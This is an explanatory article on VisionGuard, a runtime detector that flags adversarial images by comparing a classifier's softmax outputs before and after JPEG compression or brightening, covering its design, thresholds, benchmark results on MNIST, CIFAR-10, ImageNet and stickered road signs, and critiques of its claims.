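# VisionGuard, a runtime detector of adversarial images by Insup Lee and colleagues

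## What problem was VisionGuard built to solve?

VisionGuard is a method for detecting images that someone has altered to make a neural network mislabel them. It runs alongside an image classifier, a network that assigns a label to a picture, while the system is in use. It raises an alarm when the classifier's output shifts too far after a harmless change to the picture, such as compression or brightening. A group at the University of Pennsylvania developed it from 2020 onward, with self-driving cars as the main example. *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022) describes it most fully.

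### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network uses these numbers to compute a raw score for each possible label. A final step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. If z_c is the score for label c, the probability of c is exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all the labels. These probabilities add up to 1, and together they are called the softmax output. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

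For example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained a classifier called LISA-CNN whose softmax output gives a probability for each of 17 common American road signs. They then put black and white stickers on a stop sign and photographed it. From five feet away and straight on, the output was 0.64 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.11 for "Lane Ends", with the remaining quarter spread over the other 15 labels. From the same distance but 15 degrees to the side, it was 0.39 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.30 for "Stop". The classifier predicted the same wrong label both times, but only the full list of probabilities shows that "Stop" was close behind in the second photograph.

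The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the notation of the VisionGuard paper, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x with true label L(x), so that the classifier f gives the altered image x* = x + δ a label other than L(x). An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) note in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that neural networks are usually robust to random noise but vulnerable to small changes that an attacker has computed from the network itself. The classifier's confidence does not give much warning either. A second classifier in the road-sign experiment, GTSRB-CNN, which Eykholt and colleagues trained mainly on German signs, assigned a probability of 0.99 to "Speed Limit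 80" for a stickered stop sign 40 feet away.

Researchers have not settled why adversarial images exist. The explanations that Feinman and colleagues review include dense pockets of misclassified images around every normal one, the largely linear behaviour of deep networks, and class boundaries that run too close to the training data. Kantaros and colleagues work from a simpler idea, that an image with more pixels gives an attacker more possible changes to try. In their tests, the datasets with larger images were easier to attack, but those datasets also differed in content and in the classifier attacked, so image size is not the only possible explanation.

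### Digital and physical attacks

A digital attack changes the pixel values that go into the classifier. An ImageNet picture at the size the Penn group used has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 values, and an attacker can change many of them by amounts too slight for a person to notice. However, Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* that digital attacks typically assume the attacker can feed data straight into the classifier, which may not be true for a robot or a car that gets its images from its own cameras.

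A physical attack changes the object in front of the camera, such as a road sign. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle but faces other difficulties. A camera may not register very faint changes, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, the attacker cannot control what is behind the sign, and the distance and angle change as the car approaches. Physical perturbations therefore have to be visible, and Eykholt and colleagues made theirs look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

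Their stickers made LISA-CNN label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a moving car. A similar set of stickers made GTSRB-CNN output "Speed Limit 80" at 80% of the stationary positions and in 87.5% of the video frames. (Kantaros and colleagues reprint photographs of the two stickered signs and say that both were misclassified as "speed limit 35", but the labels in the original experiment were 45 and 80.) The researchers had cropped each image by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the average rate at which the stickers produced the intended label fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN.

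The Penn group tested VisionGuard against four digital attacks and this physical one:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, alters the whole image in a single quick step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, repeats that step many times while keeping the total change within a limit. (Feinman and colleagues describe essentially the same procedure as the "basic iterative method".)
- JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, alters the pixels that do most to push the image towards a chosen wrong label.
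- CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for a very small change that still produces the wrong label.
- RP2, short for robust physical perturbations, is the method behind the stickers, and it designs markings that keep working across distances and angles.

### How to score a detector

A detector can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm. The true-positive rate is the fraction of adversarial images it flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of clean images it flags. Like most detectors, VisionGuard gives each image a score and flags those that reach a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

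The AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, clean images tend to score higher than adversarial ones.

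The AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how well a detector would work in a car. Kantaros and colleagues take 55 frames per second as a typical rate for an object-recognition network in driving. A detector that checked every frame at that rate, with a false-positive rate of only 1%, would raise a false alarm about every two seconds when there was no attack. Two detectors with the same AUC can differ a great deal at the low false-positive rates that a driver could tolerate.

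In the digital tests, Kantaros and colleagues counted every attacked image as a positive, even if the attack failed to change the label. They also counted every clean image that the classifier got wrong. Their ImageNet classifier is right 73.4% of the time, so roughly a quarter of clean ImageNet images would count as positives. The resulting AUC partly measures how well VisionGuard detects the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which may be useful in practice but is different from detecting tampering.

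### What the authors assumed

In VisionGuard's threat model, the attacker and the defender both have full knowledge of the classifier. The attacker does not know that a detector is present or how it works, and the defender does not know which attack to expect.

It is cautious to assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, since an attacker might reconstruct a car's network by studying the car. The assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the detector favours the defence much more. Meng and Chen (2017) had already argued in *MagNet* that any defence would be very difficult against an attacker who knows the detector. Kantaros and colleagues exclude such attackers because they think attacks designed to evade a known detector take too much computation to run in real time. VisionGuard is meant for systems that process images as they arrive, so a digital attacker has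 to compute each perturbation in time for the next image. The threat model still includes physical attacks, because the attacker can prepare stickers in advance.

The third assumption, that the defender does not know the attack, shaped the design most directly. Such a defender cannot sensibly train a detector on examples of the attack, so the group wanted a method that was "attack-agnostic". They also wanted it to be "dataset-agnostic", so that the same procedure would work for handwritten digits, everyday photographs and road signs without a new component for each.

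### Why the existing defences did not suit

Some defenders process every image before it reaches the classifier, for instance by compressing it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Kantaros and colleagues object that this makes the classifier less accurate on images that were never attacked. Others harden the classifier by mixing adversarial examples into its training data. This requires retraining the network, and Meng and Chen noted that nobody knew which attacks to train on or how much weight to give them. A separate detector leaves the classifier and its predictions unchanged. It can also be combined with the other two approaches, as Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues noted in the abstract of a 2020 conference talk on VisionGuard.

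Detectors also existed, and the group chose two of them for comparison. MagNet, by Meng and Chen, uses auto-encoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. Because these are trained only on normal images, they reproduce normal images closely but tend to alter adversarial ones more. One version of MagNet compares the classifier's probabilities before and after this reconstruction. VisionGuard closely resembles that version but replaces the auto-encoder with an off-the-shelf operation such as JPEG compression, so nobody has to train a new auto-encoder for each new kind of image.

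The other comparison is KDE, named after kernel density estimation, a statistical technique for measuring how crowded a region of data is. Feinman and colleagues used the values in the classifier's last hidden layer to measure how close a new image lies to the training images of the label it received, and treated an image far from all of them as suspect. They combined this with the classifier's uncertainty when parts of the network are switched off at random, and reached an AUC of 92.6% on handwritten digits. KDE leaves the classifier unchanged, but it needs the features of the whole training set to be available, which for ImageNet means 1.2 million images. Kantaros and colleagues observed in their talk abstract that small devices such as networked cameras may not have enough memory for that.

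Earlier detectors had also used image transformations. In 2018, Shixin Tian and co-authors proposed applying 45 transformations to each image of a handwritten digit and training a second network on the classifier's outputs for all of them. The classifier produces one output for each of the ten digits, so the second network takes 450 inputs. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the same method would need 45,000.

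Kantaros and colleagues add that a detector tied to a dataset may be of little use in places for which no dataset exists. This argument has limits, since the classifier must have been trained on some dataset. It seems strongest when the people deploying the classifier don't have its training data, or when conditions on the road no longer match that data. The talk abstract also describes VisionGuard as the first detector that is both attack-agnostic and dataset-agnostic. Only being dataset-agnostic looks distinctive, because MagNet and KDE had both been designed without reference to any particular attack.

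### From the 2020 preprint to the video extension

The method changed considerably between versions. Yiannis Kantaros, Taylor Carpenter, Sangdon Park, Radoslav Ivanov, Sooyong Jang, Insup Lee and James Weimer posted the first account, *VisionGuard*, as a preprint on 23 February 2020. It dealt only with digital attacks and used lossy compression to transform images.

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) added physical attacks in the conference paper, which they presented online on 20 May 2021 at ICCPS, the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls something physical, such as a car or an insulin pump.) This version has the longer title and includes two additions, the group's own collection of road signs with stickers on them and a test on footage from a moving car. Kaustubh Sridhar and Yahan Yang joined as authors, and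 Park, Ivanov and Jang were no longer listed. On 21 April 2022 the group replaced the preprint's text with the longer account, under the new title but in the same 2020 record. A citation to "VisionGuard, 2020" may therefore refer to either of two rather different papers.

In 2023 Ramneet Kaur, Kantaros, Wenwen Si, Weimer and Lee extended the method to video by taking a majority vote over several frames. The first three shared equal credit for the paper.

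### Insup Lee's part

Lee is one of several authors on every version, and Kantaros, then a postdoctoral researcher at Penn, is first author of both the 2020 and 2021 papers. However, Penn's ASSET Center, founded in 2022 for work on safe and explainable AI, lists Lee as the faculty member on its *VisionGuard* project page.

VisionGuard came out of a larger project that Lee also led as principal investigator. Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the project, which dealt with the safety of autonomous vehicles that contain learned components and was funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA. The seven people who wrote the first VisionGuard preprint were all on the team, and the 2021 paper acknowledges the same contract number. The plan was to show by analysis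 at design time that a vehicle is safe if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold, and to use monitors at run time to check that they do. VisionGuard fits the second part of this plan, since a safety argument that relies on a sign classifier fails once somebody has put misleading stickers on the signs.

Lee had long been interested in run-time checking. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Short Biography*, Lee co-founded the PRECISE Center, which works on embedded and cyber-physical systems, in 2008, and received a test-of-time award in 2019 for research on monitoring software as it runs. It describes Lee's research as focused on the safety, security and timeliness of "life-critical embedded systems". Adversarial attacks became a larger part of that research around the time of VisionGuard. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Engineering receives $6 million Department of Defense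 grant for AI research* (2020) names Lee as leader of a project on making machine learning less vulnerable to them. Lee, Kantaros, Kaur and Yang were still working together on run-time monitors in 2025. That year, their paper on systems facing conditions absent from their training data was nominated for an award at ICCPS, the conference where VisionGuard had been presented, according to the PRECISE Center's *PRECISE Paper Nominated for Best Paper Award at ICCPS 2025* (2025).

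## How does VisionGuard decide that an image has been attacked?

VisionGuard runs the classifier on the image as it arrived and again on a slightly altered copy, then measures how far apart the two outputs are. Kantaros and colleagues set this out in four steps:

1. The classifier processes the incoming image x and produces its softmax output, g(x).
2. VisionGuard applies a transformation t to the image, which gives a second image x' = t(x).
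3. The same classifier processes x' and produces g(x').
4. VisionGuard computes a score J from the two outputs and raises an alarm if J is at least τ, the detection threshold.

Whoever deploys VisionGuard picks the transformation in advance. It should preserve the image's true label (a stop sign is still a stop sign after brightening) and remove detail that the classifier doesn't need. Lee's group tried several transformations, and some worked far better than others. They chose light JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 92 out of 100, to detect digital attacks, and strong brightening to detect stickers. They also tried rotation and a zoom-out that shrinks the picture and fills the border with black.

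VisionGuard keeps the classifier's prediction for the original image, so a transformation that disrupts the classifier's output leads to false alarms, not wrong labels. The four steps only require running the classifier and reading its probabilities, which is less access than the threat model allows the defender.

### The score

The score uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two softmax outputs p and q it is

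KL(p, q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c),

where the sum runs over all the labels c. Each label contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability in p. The divergence is zero when the outputs are identical and has no upper limit. Because the weights come from the first distribution, KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) usually differ. VisionGuard computes both and keeps the smaller:

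J(x, x') = min( KL(g(x), g(x')), KL(g(x'), g(x)) ).

Here are two invented cases for a classifier with three labels, using natural logarithms:

| g(x) | g(x') | KL(g(x), g(x')) | KL(g(x'), g(x)) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.15, 0.75, 0.10) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In the second case, the smaller divergence is 0.15 ln(0.15/0.70) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.20) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10), or −0.23 + 0.99 + 0 = 0.76. The group used a threshold of 0.43 for LISA-CNN, the American sign classifier. At that threshold, VisionGuard would pass the first image and flag the second.

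The predicted label changes in the second case, but a change of label is neither necessary nor sufficient for an alarm. If a two-label classifier's output moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted label changes but J is still below 0.001. A large drop in confidence can raise an alarm even if the predicted label stays the same. By contrast, the entropy-based detector that Kaur and colleagues later used for comparison filters the image and flags it only if the predicted label changes.

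### Why an attacked image might be less stable

Kantaros and colleagues base VisionGuard on the observation that certain transformations change the classifier's output much more for attacked images than for clean ones. Their experiments test this directly. Their explanation is more speculative, and they mostly word it with "may". They think larger images give attackers more to work with, so they suggest that compression helps by discarding features the classifier doesn't need, including the attacker's changes. The output would then move back from the wrong label towards the right one, and J would be large. For physical attacks, they point out that black stickers become harder to see as the image gets brighter. Their photographs show this, but they did not separately test whether it is why the output changes.

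Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used the same reasoning in an earlier detector, *Feature Squeezing*. They argued that a classifier's input space is often "unnecessarily large" and that this gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial images. Their detector reduced the number of colour levels in an image or smoothed it, and rejected the image if this changed the classifier's prediction by more than a threshold. VisionGuard has the same basic design but uses different transformations. The revised VisionGuard paper discusses other detectors that use transformations but does not cite *Feature Squeezing*.

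A second possible explanation is that an attack making the smallest sufficient change tends to leave the image just across the boundary between two labels, where almost any further change could move it back. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, propose this as the reason for a related result. They slid a small opaque square across more than 1,800 test images and recorded how uncertain the classifier became at each position. Images altered by nine different attacks produced more uncertainty on average than the originals did. This is good evidence that attacked images are less stable, at least on CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour photographs. The boundary explanation remains a conjecture, since the experiment did not measure how close the images were to a boundary. If it is right, VisionGuard should find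 it harder to detect an attack that pushes an image well past the boundary.

Whichever explanation is correct, VisionGuard also needs the classifier's output on clean images to stay stable when they are transformed, and this may depend on the classifier. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 clean images that EfficientNetB0, a compact network for small devices, had labelled correctly. JPEG compression at quality 90, slightly stronger than VisionGuard's usual setting, made the network mislabel 9% of them, and compression at quality 75 made it mislabel 15.8%. None of the 14 transformation settings restored the right label for more than 0.6% of the images attacked with FGSM, the single-step attack.

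The opportunity for detection that Mukta and colleagues see here is unproven, because they counted how often the right label came back, not how far the output moved. If an attacked image stays mislabelled, its output may have jumped to another wrong label, which VisionGuard would probably catch, or it may have hardly moved. If most of these outputs hardly moved, a detector of this type would flag clean images more often than attacked ones. The Penn group's larger digital tests used ResNet-type networks, so they don't show how VisionGuard would behave on a compact network like this one.

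Researchers still use the instability signal, sometimes alongside other measurements. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use models that match images to text and measure how an image's similarity to a fixed set of phrases shifts under weak transformations. They train a small network to decide from these shifts and several other measurements whether the image is adversarial, whereas VisionGuard compares a single score with a threshold.

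### Choosing the threshold

Kantaros and colleagues set the threshold τ using clean images and attacked versions of them, which they produce with any attack or a mixture of attacks. They compute J for every image, then work out the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) at each possible threshold. They choose the threshold whose rates come closest to those of a perfect detector, which means minimising √(FPR² + (1 − TPR)²).

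This rule gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms. On AdvNet, the group's own collection of clean and stickered traffic signs, VisionGuard flagged 80% of the attacked images and 19% of the clean ones at the LISA-CNN threshold of 0.43. If one sign in a thousand on a real road had been tampered with, and a car photographed each sign once, VisionGuard would flag about 190 clean signs out of 1,000 and have an 80% chance of flagging the tampered one. An operator who expected attacks to be rare would want a much higher threshold and have to accept more missed attacks. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the user and the situation.

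Thresholds also don't carry over well between settings. Kaur and colleagues used 0.43 for LISA-CNN but 0.78 for GTSRB-CNN, the German sign classifier, with the same brightening for both. For ImageNet photographs containing an adversarial patch (a conspicuous printed pattern meant to make the classifier give a chosen label), they gave 3.6 as an example of a threshold that works. Both invented images above would score far below 3.6 and raise no alarm.

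All this weakens the claim that VisionGuard is "attack-agnostic". The four steps don't refer to any attack, but the threshold comes partly from attacked images, and somebody has to decide which attacks to include. If the real attack is different, the false-positive rate won't change, because it depends only on clean images, but the true-positive rate may fall. The digital tests don't show how serious this is, because the group reported the AUC for them rather than results at a fixed threshold. The group did apply thresholds from AdvNet to new footage of traffic signs, but the attacks in that footage were of much the same kind as AdvNet's.

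The claim that VisionGuard is "dataset-agnostic" has a similar problem, since a setting with no dataset would also have no images for choosing τ. A modest sample would probably be enough, which is a much lighter requirement than a training set.

A defender could avoid depending on known attacks by setting the threshold from clean images alone. Mukta and colleagues propose this for their own two-pass detector. The threshold could, for example, be the value that only 1% of clean images exceed. The defender would then control the false-alarm rate from the start, but would not know in advance what share of attacks the detector would catch. This seems the more consistent choice for a system said to work without knowledge of its attacker.

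### The smaller or the larger divergence?

Kantaros and colleagues give no reason for taking the smaller of the two divergences, and the choice may have been a mistake. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, built a detector with the same structure and tested it on ImageNet with three well-known classifiers. They took the larger divergence instead, because it separated attacked from clean images significantly better in all their experiments, though they don't report by how much.

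They explain that the two divergences differ more for attacked images than for normal ones, so taking the larger value raises the scores of attacked images more. As an invented example, suppose the classifier is very confident about an attacked image, with an output of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), and the output after the transformation is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). KL(g(x), g(x')) weights the change in the second label by its original probability, 0.005, so that change has little effect on the total of 0.65. KL(g(x'), g(x)) weights it by 0.49, and the total is 1.91. In the first example above, where the output hardly changed, the two values were 0.012 and 0.014.

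Both values would raise an alarm for this image at the LISA-CNN threshold of 0.43, but only the larger would at the GTSRB-CNN threshold of 0.78. A fair comparison would need a new threshold, because using the larger value also increases the scores of clean images. It can help only if it increases them by less than it increases the scores of attacked images, as Nesti and colleagues found.

The VisionGuard group knew of this result by 2023. Kaur and colleagues mention it when they describe the method, and say they kept the minimum to stay consistent with the original paper. Keeping the minimum makes their results easier to compare with the earlier ones, but the results may therefore understate what the method can do. The evidence for the maximum comes from digital attacks, so it is still unclear how much the maximum would help with stickers.

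### Storage and running time

VisionGuard takes up no disk space beyond what the classifier already needs. KDE has to store the features of its training images, and MagNet its auto-encoders, which are tiny, at 24 KB for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and 16 KB for CIFAR-10. Kantaros and colleagues measured the following on a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processor:

| Images | VisionGuard, time per image | MagNet, time per image | KDE, time per image | KDE, storage |
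|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0016 s | 0.002 s | 0.0006 s | 5.1 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0187 s | 0.011 s | 0.0005 s | 4.2 MB |
| AdvNet | 0.0179 s | not tested | 0.0004 s | 901 KB |
| ImageNet | 0.08 s | not tested | 0.0003 s | about 4.8 GB |

VisionGuard's smaller storage requirement matters mainly for ImageNet, since a few megabytes would be no obstacle for most devices. It also takes less preparation, which is probably more important. VisionGuard needs only a transformation and a threshold, whereas extracting the ImageNet features for KDE took about 36 hours, and the group gave up on MagNet for ImageNet because the auto-encoders had not finished training after two weeks.

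Once set up, KDE was faster than VisionGuard on all four datasets, and on ImageNet by a factor of more than 250. Kantaros and colleagues attribute this to KDE not transforming the image, and they attribute VisionGuard's longer times on larger images to JPEG compression. The second run of the classifier probably adds more time than the compression. When Mukta and colleagues timed the parts separately on an ordinary processor, JPEG compression took 0.74 milliseconds per image, while a single run of the classifier took between 390 and 844 milliseconds, depending on the network. Kaur and colleagues note that the system could process the original and the altered copy in parallel, which would reduce the delay but not the total computation.

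Kantaros and colleagues conclude that VisionGuard is fast enough for driving, but they understate its speed by more than half. VisionGuard needs 0.08 seconds per image, so it can check 1/0.08 = 12.5 images per second, or every fifth frame at 55 frames per second. They instead multiply 0.08 by 55 and take the result, 4.4, to be the number of frames VisionGuard can analyse per second, which would be every twelfth frame. That result is actually the number of frames that arrive during one check.

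Kaur and colleagues do the calculation correctly in the 2023 paper, dividing the time per check by the time between frames. For the small images of traffic signs, both times are about 0.018 seconds, so VisionGuard can only just keep up with every frame at 55 frames per second. The time per check leaves out finding the sign in the camera image and following it from frame to frame. But it comes from a general-purpose processor, and a car with hardware designed for neural networks would probably need less time.

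## How well does it detect digital attacks, and what if the attacker knows about it?

VisionGuard detected digital attacks very well on large photographs. It did about as well as older detectors on handwritten digits, and worse on small colour photographs. Kantaros and colleagues got these results using JPEG compression at quality 92 and attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

### The tests and the scores

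The group used three standard sets of images, each with its own classifier. For MNIST (handwritten digits), it used a small network that labels 97.2% of test images correctly. For CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories), it used ResNet-56, which is right 93.7% of the time. For ImageNet, it used ResNet-50 and a random sample of 2,000 images.

They ran FGSM at four strengths and PGD, JSMA and CW at three each, which makes 13 settings. JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, leaving ten settings there. The table gives the AUC averaged over the settings:

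| Images | Settings | VisionGuard | MagNet | KDE | Settings in which VisionGuard was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 81.8% | 79.2% | 81.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 87.4% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 95.0% | no result | 47.6% | 10 |

On MNIST, KDE was best in four of the remaining settings and MagNet in one. VisionGuard was best against JSMA at every strength but weak against FGSM. At the highest FGSM strength, its AUC was 57.1%, not much better than guessing, while KDE reached 92.0%. On CIFAR-10, VisionGuard came last in nine of the 13 settings. It trailed the best detector by 0.2 to 12.8 percentage points, with the largest gap again at the highest FGSM strength.

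On ImageNet, VisionGuard's scores ranged from 85.6% to 99.8%, and eight of the ten were above 90%. KDE scored between 43.2% and 54.9%, about what random guessing would give. The group could not train MagNet's auto-encoders for images of this size.

Kantaros and colleagues conclude that VisionGuard outperforms both detectors in "scalability and detection performance". The scalability claim is well supported. The detection claim is true on ImageNet, but only against one rival that wasn't working. On MNIST the detectors are roughly tied, and on CIFAR-10 the claim is false. The introduction to the 2020 version more accurately describes VisionGuard's performance on these two small datasets as "comparable" to that of the others.

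A comparison with *Feature Squeezing*, the earlier detector with the same basic design, would have been more informative. The group tried one similar transformation on ImageNet, a median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. VisionGuard's average AUC was 87.5% with this filter in place of JPEG compression. Compression at quality 92 did better in nine of the ten settings, so JPEG seems to be an improvement.

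Detection on ImageNet also depended on the quality setting. Average AUC was 95.0% at quality 92, 88.4% at 75 and 87.2% at 98. If the group picked 92 because it did best on these same images, the reported scores are somewhat optimistic. The group says all these options performed similarly on MNIST.

The highest score is also for an attack that a person would probably notice. On ImageNet, VisionGuard's AUC was 99.8% against FGSM at strength 0.2, which shifts nearly every colour value by 0.2. That is a fifth of the full range if the values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the paper's definition of CW. At strength 0.01, where the change would be hard to see, the AUC was 89.7%.

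But stronger attacks weren't always easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, VisionGuard's AUC fell from 84.1% to 76.9% as FGSM got stronger, and on MNIST it fell from 93.7% to 79.8% as PGD did. This fits the boundary conjecture, since a stronger attack may push an image further past the boundary between two labels. On ImageNet, however, AUC rose as FGSM got stronger, so the conjecture can't fully explain the results.

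### What the scoring rule does to the AUC

Counting failed attacks as positives affects the AUC differently from counting misclassified clean images.

A failed attack leaves the image with its correct label and probably a fairly stable output, so counting it as a positive tends to lower the AUC. This may explain why VisionGuard's AUC against JSMA on MNIST rose from 71.7% to 91.7% as the attack got stronger. MagNet and KDE also improved, as one would expect if more attacks were succeeding.

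The effect of misclassified clean images can be worked out more exactly. The overall AUC is a weighted average over the two kinds of positive. Assuming one attacked copy of each clean image, and the ImageNet classifier's error rate of 26.6%, the formula is

AUC = 0.79 A + 0.21 M,

where A is the AUC for attacked images alone and M is the AUC for the clean images that the classifier got wrong. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, M has a weight of only about 3% and 6%, because the classifiers there make few mistakes.

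The formula makes the best ImageNet scores hard to explain. Even if A were 100%, an overall AUC of 99.8% would require M to be about 99%. VisionGuard would have to identify the classifier's ordinary mistakes almost perfectly, just by compressing each image slightly. That would be a remarkable result, and the group doesn't claim it. Perhaps the classifier got unusually few of the 2,000 sampled images wrong, or the group scored ImageNet differently from the way they describe.

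If the description is accurate, the misclassified images inflate the weaker results. The lowest ImageNet score, 85.6% for one of the CW settings, would correspond to about 82% for the attacked images alone. Separate figures for misclassified and attacked images would show whether this is right.

### Does ordinary noise set it off?

A detector that looks for unstable outputs might also react to harmless disturbances. To test this, Kantaros and colleagues added enough random Gaussian noise to clean images to lower the classifiers' accuracy by about 1% on average. They measured how well VisionGuard's score separated the original images from the noisy ones. The AUC was 53.65% on MNIST, 55.35% on CIFAR-10 and 44.62% on ImageNet. Because these values are all close to 50%, which is what random guessing would give, they concluded that VisionGuard "will not raise false alarms due to random noise",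 and gave dust on the camera lens as an example of such noise.

The test supports only the conclusion that mild noise doesn't shift the scores much for images that the classifier still gets right. The group left out every image that the noise caused the classifier to mislabel, and those images were the most likely to have unstable outputs. An AUC near 50% also doesn't rule out extra false alarms, because a small share of noisy images could score far above the threshold without moving the AUC much.

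Dust is a poor example of Gaussian noise because it leaves soft blotches in fixed places, whereas Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently. To find out how VisionGuard responds to dust, someone would have to take photographs through a dirty lens and count the alarms.

At least one detector based on instability has raised false alarms on ordinary low-quality images. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector meant to protect systems that recognise faked images. On a test set of 24,404 images, it flagged almost all genuine pictures saved at low JPEG quality. That detector relied on a trained model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to VisionGuard, but it is a reason to test VisionGuard on poor-quality images before relying on it.

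Resetting the detection threshold may be a fairly simple remedy. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, found that a threshold set on one kind of clean image could produce too many false alarms when conditions changed severely. Resetting it with clean images from the new conditions brought the false-positive rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases they tried, close to their target of 5%. VisionGuard has only one threshold to reset, but somebody would have to notice that conditions had changed.

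### One transformation or several?

VisionGuard relies on a single transformation. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested whether one is enough. They took 1,800 ImageNet photographs and made 600 adversarial images with each of three attacks: CW, FGSM and BIM (the basic iterative method, which is close to PGD). For each of nine types of transformation, they computed the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs before and after the transformation.

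No single transformation caught every attack reliably. The best, a smoothing filter, had an AUC of 90%, and the worst, which reduced the number of colour levels, had 58%. Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to judge an image from all nine divergences together, and it reached 97%. They trained and tested it on the same three attacks, though, so this result doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. Unlike VisionGuard, the network also needs training.

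They did not test JPEG compression itself. The nearest thing was a filter that, like JPEG, discards fine detail. Depending on its setting, it caught these shares of the attacked images:

- 98% to 99% for CW
- 69% to 87% for FGSM
- 13% to 23% for BIM

The last figure looks very different from VisionGuard's AUC of 94.5% to 98.7% against PGD on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues attacked another classifier, Inception V3, and used one threshold for all three attacks. Most of the BIM images scored below that threshold, so they weren't flagged. An AUC wouldn't reveal that problem, because each attack gets its own curve. JPEG may also work better than their filter. Running VisionGuard on their images would show which explanation is right. Until someone does, its strong results against PGD should count as results for one classifier.

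The Penn group recommends compression for digital attacks and brightening for stickers, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding. A defender who doesn't know which kind to expect would need both, which means running the classifier a third time on each image and setting a second threshold. False alarms from either check would add to the total.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

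In the two versions of their paper, Kantaros and colleagues reply differently to the worry about a detector-aware attacker, who knows VisionGuard as well as the classifier.

In the 2020 version, Kantaros and colleagues concede that such an attacker may get past VisionGuard. They suggest choosing the transformation at random for each image, so that the attacker can't predict the score. They show that the score depends heavily on the transformation. For the same CW attack on 2,000 ImageNet images, it averaged 0.07 with JPEG at quality 98, 0.13 at quality 92, 0.46 at quality 75 and 0.99 with the median filter. In a preliminary test, the AUC fell by only 2% to 5% when the attacker's estimate of the score was far from the true value.

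This is encouraging but limited, because the test covers an attacker who guessed badly, not one who had allowed for the randomness. Randomizing also requires a separate threshold for each of the four options, since a score of 0.4 would be high for one and low for another. Three of the options are weaker than JPEG at quality 92, and the average AUC on ImageNet across all four is 89.5%, compared with 95.0% for quality 92 alone. The defender would therefore lose more than five points even against attacks that don't take the detector into account.

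*GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on reusing detectors across different networks, notes that others have shown that attackers who plan for detectors of this kind can often defeat them. Nesti and colleagues report that randomness did not help in their experiments, although the randomness they describe was added noise, not a random choice among transformations.

The revised version drops the randomness test and excludes attackers who know about the detector, on the grounds that their attacks would be too slow. Kantaros and colleagues mainly cite the time that ordinary attacks take. The CW attack took 16.39 seconds per ImageNet image, and they expect an attack that must also evade the detector to take longer. At 55 frames per second, a car's camera would record about 900 frames in that time.

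If detector-aware attacks are too slow to use at runtime, so is every ImageNet attack on which VisionGuard scored best. PGD took 8.46 seconds per ImageNet image, and even FGSM took 0.17 seconds, or more than nine frames. The revised paper nevertheless lists CW among the attacks that are "fast enough to craft at runtime".

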